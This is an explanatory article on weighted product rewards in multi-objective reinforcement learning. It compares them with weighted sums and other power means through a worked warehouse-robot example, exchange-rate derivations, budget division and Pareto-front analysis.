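# Rewards built as a weighted product of goals, and how they trade competing goals against each other

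## What a weighted product reward is

A weighted product reward is a formula for training a machine that has more than one goal. The designer scores each goal from 0 (wholly unmet) to 1 (fully met), raises each score to a power that reflects the goal's importance, and multiplies the results. The machine learns to make this product as large as it can. The product is also called the weighted geometric mean. Adding the scores is more common, and the two formulas differ most when one goal has a low score.

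### Reinforcement learning and its single number

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers call the learner the *agent*. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking: formally, a probability for every available action in every situation. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the total reward over a whole episode, usually with later rewards counted for less. If the reward at step *t* is $R_t$, the return from the start is

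$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Few tasks have only one goal. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), a paper on teaching a small four-rotor drone to fly, points out that even the pendulum task, among the simplest test problems in OpenAI's Gym, balances separate penalties on angle, velocity and acceleration. The standard algorithms still need a single number to rank any two courses of action, because with separate scores each course is often better on a different goal. Somebody therefore has to decide how to combine the goals into one number, which is called scalarisation.

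Some researchers think that combining goals into one number loses too much. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) respond to another paper's claim that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. They point out that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict priority where the slightest gain on the first goal outranks any gain on the second. They also argue that an agent that receives only the combined reward has nothing to help it adapt when its designers change the balance between goals, whereas an agent that receives each goal's reward separately can follow the current balance while learning about others. Both objections apply to a product as much as to a sum. Most designers accept the loss and still use a formula to combine the goals.

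### The two formulas

Both are built from the same terms. A *satisfaction term*, written *f*, is a score from 0 to 1 for one goal, which designers have to compute from a raw measurement. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated bodies for testing learning algorithms, provides a standard function for this. The function returns 1 while the measurement is inside a desired range and, if the designer sets a margin, falls smoothly outside it. In the suite's running task, the score is forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1, so a body moving at 5 metres per second scores 0.5.

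A *weight*, written *w*, is a non-negative number giving a goal's importance. *Normalised* weights sum to 1. The *weighted sum* is

$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

and the *weighted product* is

$$R = f_1^{w_1} \times f_2^{w_2} \times \dots$$

When the weights are normalised, the weighted product and the weighted sum both lie between the worst score and the best, so if every goal scores 0.7, both equal 0.7. The product never exceeds the sum, and equals it only when all the goals with nonzero weight have the same score.

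Each goal's weight is the exponent on its score. Raising a score between 0 and 1 to a small power moves it towards 1, so a score of 0.1 becomes 0.32 at weight 0.5 and 0.79 at weight 0.1. A goal with a low weight therefore does little to lower the product, and at weight 0 it has no effect because its factor is 1. The exception is a score of exactly 0. Zero raised to any positive power is still 0, so one wholly unmet goal makes the entire reward 0, however small its positive weight.

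### A warehouse robot with two goals

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse, and its owner wants both speed and care. The owner gives each goal a weight of 0.5 and compares two policies. The hasty policy scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for care. The steady policy scores 0.5 for both.

| Policy | Speed | Care | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
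| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the hasty robot's weighted sum is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as the steady robot's. The weighted product is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which gives √0.09 = 0.3 for the hasty robot and √0.25 = 0.5 for the steady one. Under the sum, any weight above 0.5 on speed puts the hasty robot ahead, but under the product the two robots tie only when that weight reaches about 0.73.

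Taking logarithms makes the reason visible:

$$\log R = w_1 \log f_1 + w_2 \log f_2 + \dots$$

The logarithm of the product is therefore a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. The logarithm is much steeper near 0 than near 1. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers log *f* by 0.12 (in natural logarithms), while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69, nearly six times as much.

Ranking definite outcomes by *R* or by log *R* gives the same order, because a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises. The order can change when outcomes are uncertain and the agent maximises an average. Suppose the robot must choose between the steady policy and a gamble that scores (1, 1) half the time and (0.01, 0.01) the other half. The gamble has a slightly higher average product than the steady policy, 0.505 against 0.5, but a much lower average logarithm, −2.30 against −0.69. *Multiplicative Rewards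 in Markovian Models* (2025) gives a similar example for rewards multiplied over time steps instead of across goals, where one action has the higher expected product and another has the higher expected sum of logarithms. A designer who swaps the product for its logarithm, perhaps because sums are easier to compute with, may therefore be training the agent to prefer different policies.

A third policy, clumsy, scores 0.4 for speed and 0.4 for care. The steady policy scores higher on both goals, so nobody who cares about those two goals has a reason to choose clumsy. Switching between hasty and steady, in either direction, improves one goal and worsens the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. If these three policies are all the robot can manage, the front consists of hasty and steady. As long as every weight is positive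 and every score is above zero, both formulas rise when any score rises, so both always rank steady above clumsy. They can differ only in which policy on the front they rank highest. When one score is zero, the product is zero whatever the other score is, so a robot that smashes every parcel earns nothing whether its speed score is 0.2 or 0.9.

### Where the form comes from

Raising each score to a power set by its importance, then multiplying the results, is a much older method than reinforcement learning. In decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options with several criteria, it is called the weighted product model. Early references include Percy Bridgman's *Dimensional Analysis* (1922) and Miller and Starr's *Executive Decisions and Operations Research* (1969). The method was attractive there because it works with criteria measured in different units. Switching a criterion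 from pounds to kilograms multiplies every option's total by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change, whereas under a sum the switch can reverse it.

Weighted sums and weighted products can rank options differently even when all the criteria use the same units. Take three options judged on four criteria, with weights 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25. The first option has values 25, 20, 15 and 30, the second has 10, 30, 20 and 30, and the third has 30, 10, 30 and 10. The weighted sums are 21.5, 22 and 22, so the first option ranks last. The weighted products are about 20.6, 20.5 and 19.3, so the first option, the only one without a value of 10, ranks highest.

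The same expression appeared in economics in 1928, when the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas modelled manufacturing output as a constant times labour to one power times capital to another, with the two powers summing to 1. They estimated labour's power at about three quarters. The Cobb–Douglas function later became a standard model of consumer preferences as well. In that model, a consumer who maximises the function spends a share of the budget equal to the weight $w_i$ on good *i*, whatever the prices.

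In 1950, John Nash also derived a product, from a short list of axioms about bargaining. Under his rule, two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that person would get if the talks failed. With goals in place of bargainers, Nash's rule becomes an equal-weight product, and the outcome of failed talks becomes the level of each measurement that scores zero.

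### Who first multiplied rewards on purpose?

Mysore and colleagues made the fullest early case for multiplying rewards in reinforcement learning in December 2020. Addition was the most common method they had found in the literature, and they objected that it lets a high score on one objective make up for neglect of another. They wanted something closer to a logical AND, so they borrowed from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree and often uses multiplication for "and". Their reward is the geometric mean of the component scores, with a small constant added to each so that none reaches zero. In the notation above, each of *K* goals has weight 1/*K*. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to propose multiplying rewards as "a deliberate design choice" for better learning.

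Park and colleagues had already published a multiplied reward in November 2019, in *Learning Predict-and-Simulate Policies from Unorganized Human Motion Data*. They trained simulated human figures to follow recorded movement, and multiplied four scores for matching the pose, the joint velocities, the positions of the feet and the centre of mass. They explained that they multiplied the scores instead of adding them so that the character would earn reward only when it met all the conditions at once. They reported that this made control more accurate but took more computation. They credited the argument to *Scalable Muscle-Actuated Human Simulation and Control*, an August 2019 paper by Lee, Park and colleagues on simulating a body with 346 muscles.

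Other researchers added much the same four quantities instead of multiplying them. *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis* (2020) uses a weighted sum of scores for a simulated human's pose (weight 0.3), velocity (0.1), extremity positions (0.5) and centre of mass (0.1). Park and colleagues presented multiplication as a way to do without individual weights, but their formula contains something equivalent. Each of their scores has the form exp(−error/σ²), where a larger σ means that a given error lowers the score less. Raising such a score to the power *w* has the same effect as dividing σ² by *w*, so choosing the four values of σ amounts to choosing four weights.

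Other uses before December 2020 are weaker evidence against the claim, since they multiply rewards without giving the choice much emphasis. Tassa and colleagues noted in 2018 that scores between 0 and 1 stay in that range whether a designer averages or multiplies them, which in effect suggests doing either. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, an informal preprint about an agent that plans ahead by simulation, multiplied basic rewards such as energy and health, along with a factor that is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 once it is dead. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (November 2020) rewards a one-legged hopping robot with a height score times a speed score. The height score is either 1 or 0, with the threshold at 0.7 in the simulator's units, while the speed score rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at a speed of 2. A hopper travelling at speed 1 therefore earns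 0.5 if its body is high enough and 0 if it is not.

Mysore and colleagues can still claim a narrower contribution. They studied the multiplication itself, recommended it for control problems in general, and compared it with addition on four standard test tasks and their drone, whereas Park and colleagues gave their own comparison only one sentence.

None of these robot rewards gives each goal an explicit exponent based on its importance, but REINVENT, an open-source drug design program, can. Its agent writes candidate molecules symbol by symbol and receives a reward for each molecule. According to *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, the program can raise each component score to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and take a root that normalises the weights. The components may include predicted properties, similarity to known molecules, and how well a molecule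 fits its target in simulation. One REINVENT run in *Optimal Molecular Design* gave a weight of 0.6 to its main component, a model that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein.

Recent papers still use both sums and products. *Olaf* (2025), on a walking robot version of the animated snowman, adds four groups of terms: imitating the reference motion, restraining the actions, respecting physical limits and softening impacts. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies a score for where a robot's base stands by a score for the pose it must reach. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses multiplication to grade a language model's written reasoning, with one factor for each kind of poor step. Each factor equals 1 − λ*r*, where *r* is the fraction of steps with that fault and λ is a constant below 1. The importance of a fault is set by λ rather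 than by an exponent, and the factor can never reach zero. If λ is 0.5, reasoning in which every step has the fault still keeps half its reward.

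## How a product trades one goal against another, compared with a sum

The hasty warehouse robot scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for care. Suppose it could handle parcels a little more gently by driving a little more slowly. Whether that change raises its reward depends on the *exchange rate* between the goals, which is how much speed the robot can lose per unit of care it gains before its reward drops. This rate is constant under a weighted sum, but under a weighted product it depends on the robot's current scores.

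### The exchange rate

Let speed be goal 1 and care goal 2. If the scores change by small amounts $\Delta f_1$ and $\Delta f_2$, the weighted sum changes by $w_1 \Delta f_1 + w_2 \Delta f_2$. The robot breaks even when that change is zero, which means

$$-\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_2} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

With equal weights, 0.01 of care is worth 0.01 of speed, whether care stands at 0.1 or at 0.9.

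For the product it is easier to work with the logarithm, since *R* stays the same exactly when log *R* does. A small change Δ*f* in a score changes its logarithm by about Δ*f*/*f*. The robot therefore breaks even when $w_1 \Delta f_1 / f_1 + w_2 \Delta f_2 / f_2 = 0$, and the exchange rate is

$$-\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_2} = \frac{w_2 f_1}{w_1 f_2}$$

Under a product, the trade-off rate is the ratio of the weights multiplied by the ratio of the scores, so the goal with the lower score counts for more than it would under a sum. With equal weights, the rate at (0.9, 0.1) is 9, and a gain of 0.01 in care offsets a loss of about 0.09 in speed. The exact figure is 0.082, because the rate falls as care improves. For the steady robot, at (0.5, 0.5), the rate is 1, the same as under the sum.

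The rate falls quickly as the care score rises. The hasty robot could slow from 0.9 to 0.45 while raising its care score from 0.1 to 0.2, and its product would still be 0.3. It could then slow to 0.3 while raising its care score to 0.3, and the product would again be unchanged. The first extra tenth of care makes up for a loss of 0.45 in speed, and the next for a loss of only 0.15.

A product's exchange rate is constant in percentage terms, though. With equal weights, a 1% rise in care (from 0.1 to 0.101) makes up for a 1% fall in speed (from 0.9 to 0.891), and the same is true from any other starting point. This is why changing units doesn't change the ranking, a property that Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) call scale invariance in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

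Economists call the product's trade-off rate the marginal rate of substitution of the Cobb–Douglas function, and it also appears in statistics. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, looks for groups of people who benefit unusually from a treatment. Small groups tend to show the largest effects, so Chiu multiplies a score for the effect by the group's share of the sample raised to a power α. A small gain in share is then worth (α × effect ÷ share) times as much as an equal gain in the effect score. At α = 1, this rate is 8 for a group with an effect score of 0.8 that covers 10% of the sample, and 0.125 for a group with an effect score of 0.1 that covers 80%.

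### What a small improvement earns

The exchange rate compares two goals. To find what an improvement on one goal adds to the reward, differentiate the product with respect to that goal's score. Only the factor $f_i^{w_i}$ contains $f_i$, and its derivative is $w_i f_i^{w_i - 1}$, which is the original factor times $w_i / f_i$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial f_i} = \frac{w_i R}{f_i}$$

Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) give the equal-weight version, in which $w_i$ is 1/*N* for *N* goals, in *C-MORAL*, a method for training language models to modify drug molecules. In a sum, the slope is just $w_i$.

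For the hasty robot, with *R* = 0.3 and equal weights, the slope is 0.17 for speed and 1.5 for care. For the steady robot, both slopes are 0.5. So over any small step, a product acts like a sum whose weights depend on the robot's current speed and care. The hasty robot's relative incentives are currently the same as under a sum with 90% of the weight on care. As its care improves, the emphasis shifts back towards speed without anyone retuning the weights.

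Fan and colleagues want this behaviour for fairness. Their goals are the interests of different people, such as customers waiting for deliveries in different districts. They point out that a sum with equal weights ranks an outcome of 10 for one user and 0 for the other above an outcome of 4 for each. An equal-weight product scores these outcomes 0 and 4, which reverses the ranking. The product also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, which says that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them. If the hasty robot moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), its sum stays at 0.5 and its product rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

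Self-adjusting weights can cause problems when the scores are uncertain. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to build such weights into the training algorithm. Each goal's weight was inversely proportional to its margin, the gap between the policy's estimated return on that goal and a reference value for a bad result. These weights are the slopes of the logarithm of a product of margins. Dividing by a small margin magnifies any error in its estimate. If the true margin is 0.02 and the estimate is off by 0.01, the weight is about 33 or 100 instead of 50, whereas at a margin of 0.5 the same error gives a weight of about 1.96 or 2.04 instead of 2. The changing weights also disrupted PPO, a widely used training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on the weights staying fixed. Restricting the weights to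 a fixed range made training more stable but destroyed the property that motivated them, and the researchers found no version that kept both.

That result concerns products of *estimated returns* inside the algorithm. A designer who multiplies measured scores and gives the algorithm only the product never divides by an estimate. But noise still matters when a score is near zero. With a weight of 0.5, a measurement error of ±0.005 on a score of 0.01 can put that goal's factor anywhere between 0.07 and 0.12.

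A less welcome consequence of the slope formula is that, while one goal is near 0, progress on the others adds almost nothing to the product. This is because *R* is in the numerator. Suppose the robot's care score is 0.0001 and its speed score 0.5, with equal weights. The product is about 0.007. Raising speed to 0.6 adds less than 0.0007 to the product but would add 0.05 to the sum, roughly 75 times as much. Raising care to 0.01 multiplies the product by ten.

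Whether this helps depends on what the agent can do early in training. If a gentler grip is easy to learn, the product directs the robot to it straight away. If care takes a long time to learn, the robot gets hardly any credit for learning to drive in the meantime. It gets none if its care score is exactly 0, and if speed is also 0, it has to improve both by chance before it gets any reward. Avoiding these zeros is one use of the small constant that Mysore and colleagues added to each score.

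The neglected goal's weight determines how much neglecting it reduces the value of progress on the other goals, because every other goal's slope contains the factor $f_2^{w_2}$. At a care score of 0.0001, progress on speed is worth only 1% of what it would be under perfect care if care's weight is 0.5, and about 40% if the weight is 0.1.

Using log *R* as the reward removes this damping. The slope of log *R* is $w_i / f_i$, with no *R* in it, so the same speed improvement adds the same reward however bad care is. The exchange rate doesn't change, since *R* cancels when one slope is divided by the other. But using log *R* can change how the robot ranks gambles, and it makes a score of 0 infinitely bad.

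### Dividing a fixed budget

Limited battery charge and time act as a budget for a robot, though designers rarely set one explicitly. Suppose the robot has one unit of effort to divide between speed and care, and each goal's score equals the effort spent on it. Speed has a weight of 0.7 and care has a weight of 0.3.

Under the sum, a unit of effort earns 0.7 if it goes to speed and 0.3 if it goes to care, so the robot puts all its effort into speed and ends at (1, 0).

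Under the product, the robot gains by shifting effort for as long as the exchange rate differs from the price. Here a unit of care costs a unit of speed, so the price is 1, and the best division satisfies

$$\frac{0.3 \, f_1}{0.7 \, f_2} = 1$$

which means that $f_1 / f_2$ = 0.7/0.3. The robot spends 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on care, for a product of about 0.54. An even split would give 0.5, and putting everything into speed would give 0.

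If a unit of goal *i* costs $c_i$, the exchange rate must equal $c_2 / c_1$, so $c_1 f_1 / w_1 = c_2 f_2 / w_2$. Spending on each goal is therefore proportional to its weight, whatever the prices, which is the Cobb–Douglas rule again. *12.4 Examples*, a section of an economics textbook, derives the rule for a consumer buying two goods. One of its exercises covers a consumer who cares only about the total and spends everything on the cheaper good. The split also stays at 0.7 to 0.3 under some kinds of diminishing returns, such as when each score is the square root of the spending on it, or any other power common to all the goals.

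Now suppose each unit of care takes twice as much effort, perhaps because the parcels are more fragile. The robot still puts 0.3 of its effort into care, so its care score halves to 0.15, and its speed stays at 0.7. The worse-served goal still counts for more, since at (0.7, 0.15) each unit of care is worth two units of speed. But each unit of care also takes as much effort as two units of speed, so the two effects cancel exactly and the robot's split of effort doesn't change.

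This is unwanted when the owner needs to keep the second goal at a certain level. Keeping care at 0.3 would take 0.6 of the budget and leave speed at 0.4, for a product of 0.37. Letting care fall to 0.15 raises the product to 0.44. An owner who expects the weighted product to protect the level of care may be surprised, because it protects only care's share of the budget, and the level can keep falling as each unit of care takes more of that budget.

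Constant shares can also be wasteful. If the same level of care takes ten times as much effort, the robot still puts 30% of its effort into care and gets a care score of only 0.03, even though the owner might prefer it to give up on fragile parcels and deliver the rest quickly. *The Use of Cobb-Douglas and Constant Elasticity of Substitution Utility Functions*, a piece on teaching consumer theory, calls the Cobb–Douglas form restrictive for this reason and compares it with a broader family of formulas in which the shares depend on prices. In that family, one parameter determines whether the robot would put more or less effort into a goal that has become harder to achieve.

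With a sum that weights speed at 0.7 and care at 0.3, the robot puts all its resources into speed until a unit of speed takes more than 7/3 times as many resources as a unit of care, and then puts them all into care. A small error in the owner's estimate of the resources needed can therefore flip the robot's behaviour completely, while under the product the same error changes one score slightly.

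All of this assumes that both scores can still rise. Once a score reaches its cap of 1, more effort can't raise it, so the rule for dividing effort no longer applies to it. (The textbook's example is a diner who has had enough pizza and beer, which economists call a bliss point.) Suppose the robot has 1.5 units of effort, and each unit again raises either score by 1. The product's shares would assign 1.05 units to speed, but speed reaches its cap at 1, so the robot puts 1 unit into speed and the remaining 0.5 into care. With more goals, the leftover effort goes to those still below 1, in proportion to their weights.

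The cap can also make the two formulas give the same result. With a budget of 1.5, a robot trained on the sum fills speed first, because it has the higher weight, and puts the remaining 0.5 into care, which matches the product's split. With a budget of 1.2, the sum gives 1 to speed and 0.2 to care, while the product gives 0.84 and 0.36. In this example, the formulas agree once the budget passes about 1.43, because 70% of it is then enough to max out speed. So if a designer sets the target for the most important goal low enough, the choice of formula may make no difference.

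### A compromise that no weighted sum picks

Dividing a budget is an easy case because every split is available, but an agent often has only a few workable policies. Suppose the warehouse robot has three: reckless at (1, 0.05), middling at (0.45, 0.45), and glacial at (0.05, 1).

| Policy | Sum, weight on speed 0.5 | Product, weight on speed 0.5 | Sum, weight on speed 0.7 | Product, weight on speed 0.7 |
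|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless (1, 0.05) | 0.525 | 0.224 | 0.715 | 0.407 |
| Middling (0.45, 0.45) | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Glacial (0.05, 1) | 0.525 | 0.224 | 0.335 | 0.123 |

No choice of weights makes the sum rank middling first. Middling always scores 0.45, while the scores for reckless and glacial always add up to 1.05, so at least one of them scores 0.525 or more. Yet middling is on the Pareto front, because neither of the other policies beats it on both goals.

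The product ranks middling above reckless when $0.05^{w_2}$ is less than 0.45, which happens when care's weight is more than about 0.27. By symmetry, middling ranks above glacial when speed's weight is more than about 0.27. So middling ranks first for any weight on speed from about 0.27 to 0.73.

If the middling policy improves to (0.53, 0.53), the sum ranks it first, but only for weights on speed between about 0.495 and 0.505. A designer trying weights in steps of 0.1 would find the policy at 0.5 but not at 0.4 or 0.6. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that when goals are summed, no suitable weights exist for some policies, even if the policy is the best compromise. They add that where suitable weights do exist, they can be hard to find because the agent's returns respond to the weights in a highly non-linear way.

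Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, demonstrated the problem in training. They used Deep Sea Treasure, a test in which the agent steers a submarine to a treasure of its choice. More distant treasures are worth more, and each step costs 1. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions. They trained an agent on a weighted sum at 11 settings of the weights, with 400,000 steps for each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The agent ended up with only the two extreme solutions. After discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 at a cost of 1, and the richest is worth 18.61 at a cost of 8.64. One of the solutions it missed is worth 6.78 at a cost of 7.46. On a straight line between the extremes, a treasure worth 6.78 would cost only about 3.5, so a weighted sum always scores at least one of the extremes above the missed solution.

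Shah and Jeewa also tried a rule that compares options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. In theory, this rule can reach solutions that a sum cannot, but in their experiment it found only three of the ten. Even if a formula ranks a compromise first for some weights, training may not find it. Neither of their rules was a product, so the experiment confirms the weakness of sums but doesn't show that a product would have done better.

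### Which fronts cause the problem?

Points with the same weighted sum form a straight line on a plot of care against speed. Finding the highest sum means sliding that line up and to the right until it touches the last available point. If the front sags towards the origin between its ends, that last point is always an end, whatever the line's slope. If the front bulges outwards, the last point can be in the middle. For instance, on the quarter circle where $f_1^2 + f_2^2 = 1$, a sum with both weights equal to 0.5 picks the point (0.71, 0.71), where the sum is 0.71, over the ends, where it is 0.5.

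When higher scores are better, a weighted sum has trouble with a front that sags, which is a *convex* curve. When the numbers are costs and lower is better, it has trouble with a *concave* curve instead. The budget line is the borderline case because it is straight. A sum picks one end of it unless the weights exactly match the prices, in which case every split ties.

The literature on which points a weighted sum can reach is confusing, because papers differ in whether they minimise or maximise and in how they use "concave". *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a set of lecture notes that minimises costs, correctly shows that a sum reaches only the ends of a concave front. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019), which maximises, shows that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal point when the objectives are concave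 and the set of choices is convex, and notes that they can miss some when the objectives are not concave. The two results agree once one accounts for the difference between minimising and maximising. Reinforcement learning researchers also maximise, but many of them call the sagging parts of the front "concave". For example, Vamplew and colleagues, replying to the claim that reward is enough, write that no linear weighting favours solutions in "concave regions" of the front, by which they seem to mean dents as seen from outside.

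Gao and colleagues write that the front between competing properties of a molecule is "typically strictly concave", and that averaging the scores therefore drives the solution to one extreme. They maximise their scores, so if "concave" describes the curve, they appear to have it backwards, because an average can settle on a compromise when the front is strictly concave. If they use the word as Vamplew and colleagues do, they are right about what an average does. A reader's safest test is to ignore the label and check whether the compromise lies above or below the straight line between the extremes.

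### When the missing compromise doesn't matter

The robot could toss a coin each morning and be reckless on heads and glacial on tails. Its average scores would be (0.525, 0.525), better than middling on both goals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves more generally that if an agent may choose at random, every Pareto-optimal policy, judged by its average results, has the highest weighted sum for some weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when an agent minimises its long-run average costs, the front lies on the boundary of a convex shape whose corners are policies without randomness. With *K* goals, the best policy under even a non-linear rule is a mixture of at most *K* of these policies.

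This weakens the case against sums less than it seems to. With equal weights, the coin-tossing robot ties with the purely reckless and purely glacial robots at 0.525, so the sum doesn't steer training toward the even mixture. A mixture also doesn't suit every owner. A good average doesn't help someone whose parcels arrive on a reckless day, and if the owner scores each day separately and then averages the products, the coin-tossing robot scores 0.224 and the middling one scores 0.45.

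The gap also doesn't matter when the goals hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses automated search to improve harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act as an agent. It notes that a sum can miss whole regions of a front, but reports that the fronts on its own benchmarks were narrow. On one benchmark, two harnesses made up the front early in the search, and by the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives. When one option is best on every goal, a sum and a product both rank it first.

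### What a product misses

Like a sum, a product cannot reach every point on every front. Points with the same product form a curve that bends towards the origin. Where a front also bends towards the origin, this curve can touch some points that a sum's straight line cannot, but only if the front bends less sharply than the curve. Chiu describes the same limit in the subgroup method, whose curves "still cannot reach some solutions".

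Because log *R* is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, a product can rank a point first only if a weighted sum of the log scores can. If the middling robot scored only (0.2, 0.2), it would still be on the Pareto front, since each rival scores only 0.05 on one of the goals. But at equal weights each rival's product is 0.224, compared with the robot's 0.2, and any other weights raise one rival's product further, so the product never ranks this compromise first.

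A product also can't rank options with a score of 0 against each other, because they all tie. In Chiu's example, a group in which the treatment has zero effect gets a value of 0 no matter how many people it includes, even if the group is Pareto-optimal.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, mapped which points sums and products chose on two artificial fronts, using 99 weight settings for each. Both criteria were costs between 0 and 1. For the product, Frommann turned each cost *c* into a score of 1 − *c*² and took the weighted geometric mean. On the concave front, the hard kind for costs, the sum always chose one of the two ends. The product never chose an end, where one of the scores is 0, and its choices clustered around the balanced compromise. They clustered there on the convex front too, where the sum could also reach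 the interior.

An engineer who wants a compromise that strongly favors one goal may therefore have to make the weights very unequal. On Frommann's concave front, the product with equal weights gives a first cost of about 0.57. Raising the first weight to 0.9 lowers that cost only to about 0.24, although 0 is possible. This result depends partly on how Frommann scored the costs, since a different formula would change where the scores reach 0.

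## When to choose a product, a sum, a minimum or a threshold

The weighted sum and the weighted product both belong to a family of formulas called *power means*. With normalised weights, the power mean with exponent *p* is

$$M_p = (w_1 f_1^p + w_2 f_2^p + \dots)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1, the formula is the weighted sum. It is undefined at *p* = 0 because it contains 1/*p*, but it approaches the weighted product as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, whatever the weights. Economists call this broader family constant elasticity of substitution functions and compare it with the Cobb–Douglas form.

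### How far one goal can make up for another

Differentiating the power mean gives its exchange rate:

$$-\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_2} = \frac{w_2}{w_1} \left( \frac{f_1}{f_2} \right)^{1-p}$$

The lower the exponent, the more the worse-served goal counts. For the hasty warehouse robot, at 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for care with equal weights, the figures are:

| Exponent | Rule | Hasty robot's score | Speed that a unit of care is worth |
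|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.30 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 81 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 | Unlimited |

The steady robot, at 0.5 on both goals, scores 0.5 under all of them.

A robot with perfect speed and no care gets 0.5 from the average, 0.25 from the power mean with exponent 0.5, and 0 from any power mean with exponent 0 or below. The product corresponds to exponent 0, so it is the most lenient power mean in which total failure on one goal reduces the whole reward to 0. Under the minimum, success on one goal can't make up for any shortfall on the other, so a fast robot that scores 0.1 on care gets the same reward as one that scores 0.1 on both goals.

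With exponents below 0, a compromise can also win where it would lose under a product. The robot at (0.2, 0.2) lost to at least one of its rivals, (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1), under every weighted product. The harmonic mean with equal weights ranks it first, with a score of 0.2 against about 0.095 for each rival. Negative exponents also shift effort towards a goal that becomes harder. When care takes twice as much effort, a robot maximising the minimum raises care's share of its budget from a half to two thirds, whereas a robot maximising a product keeps the share unchanged.

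In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study how to choose the exponent of a power mean when a policy affects several groups of people. They note that power means are the only rules that satisfy a set of standard fairness axioms, which include treating everyone alike and keeping the same ranking when all the scores are rescaled. The axioms don't determine the exponent, and a small change in it can produce a very different policy.

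One approach is to give the decision-maker a small set of policies, so that for every exponent from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy is close to the best available. The algorithm starts with the best policy at a very negative exponent, finds how far the exponent can rise before that policy falls too far short of the best, adds a new policy there, and repeats. The number of policies needed depends on the required accuracy and the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, but doesn't grow with the number of groups.

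In a simulated disaster with 12 clusters of neighbourhoods competing for aid, Kim and colleagues found that one policy achieved at least 71% of the best available score at every exponent they checked, and a set of four achieved 99.8%. In a maternal health programme in India, a single policy achieved 92%, so the choice of exponent hardly mattered. It mattered more for a simulated taxi serving four routes, where one policy achieved 66% and a set of three achieved 97%. Ten policies selected at random exponents achieved only 65%. Kim and colleagues mostly chose from policies they had already trained, so these figures measure how well a few policies represent that collection.

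### Writing goals as "and", "or" and "not"

An exponent of −1 means little to most people who have to specify a robot's behaviour. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, offer a small language that hides the exponents behind logical words. El Mabsout and Mancuso had also worked on the quadrotor paper, and the language generalises its geometric mean. Four rules combine or adjust the goals' scores:

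- "*A* and *B*" is the equal-weight power mean of the two scores, with an exponent of 0 or less.
- "Not *A*" is 1 minus the score of *A*.
- "*A* or *B*" is "not (not *A* and not *B*)".
- A priority offset δ changes a score *f* to (*f* + δ)/(1 + δ), which raises low scores and leaves a perfect score at 1.

With exponent 0, "speed and care" is the equal-weight product, which favours the steady robot. "Speed or care" reverses the ranking, giving the hasty robot 1 − √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.7 and the steady one 0.5. An "or" suits alternative goals, such as two ways of reaching the same shelf.

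The offset makes a goal less urgent by treating it as already partly met. For a simulated moon lander, El Mabsout and colleagues join five goals with "and". Being near the landing pad has no offset. Being very near it, touching down on the legs and having landed each have an offset of 0.1, and saving fuel has an offset of 0.5. A lander that completely fails to save fuel still gets 0.33 for that goal, while one that hasn't landed gets 0.09 for landing. The lowest scores influence learning most, so the lander first learns to approach the pad, then to land, then to save fuel.

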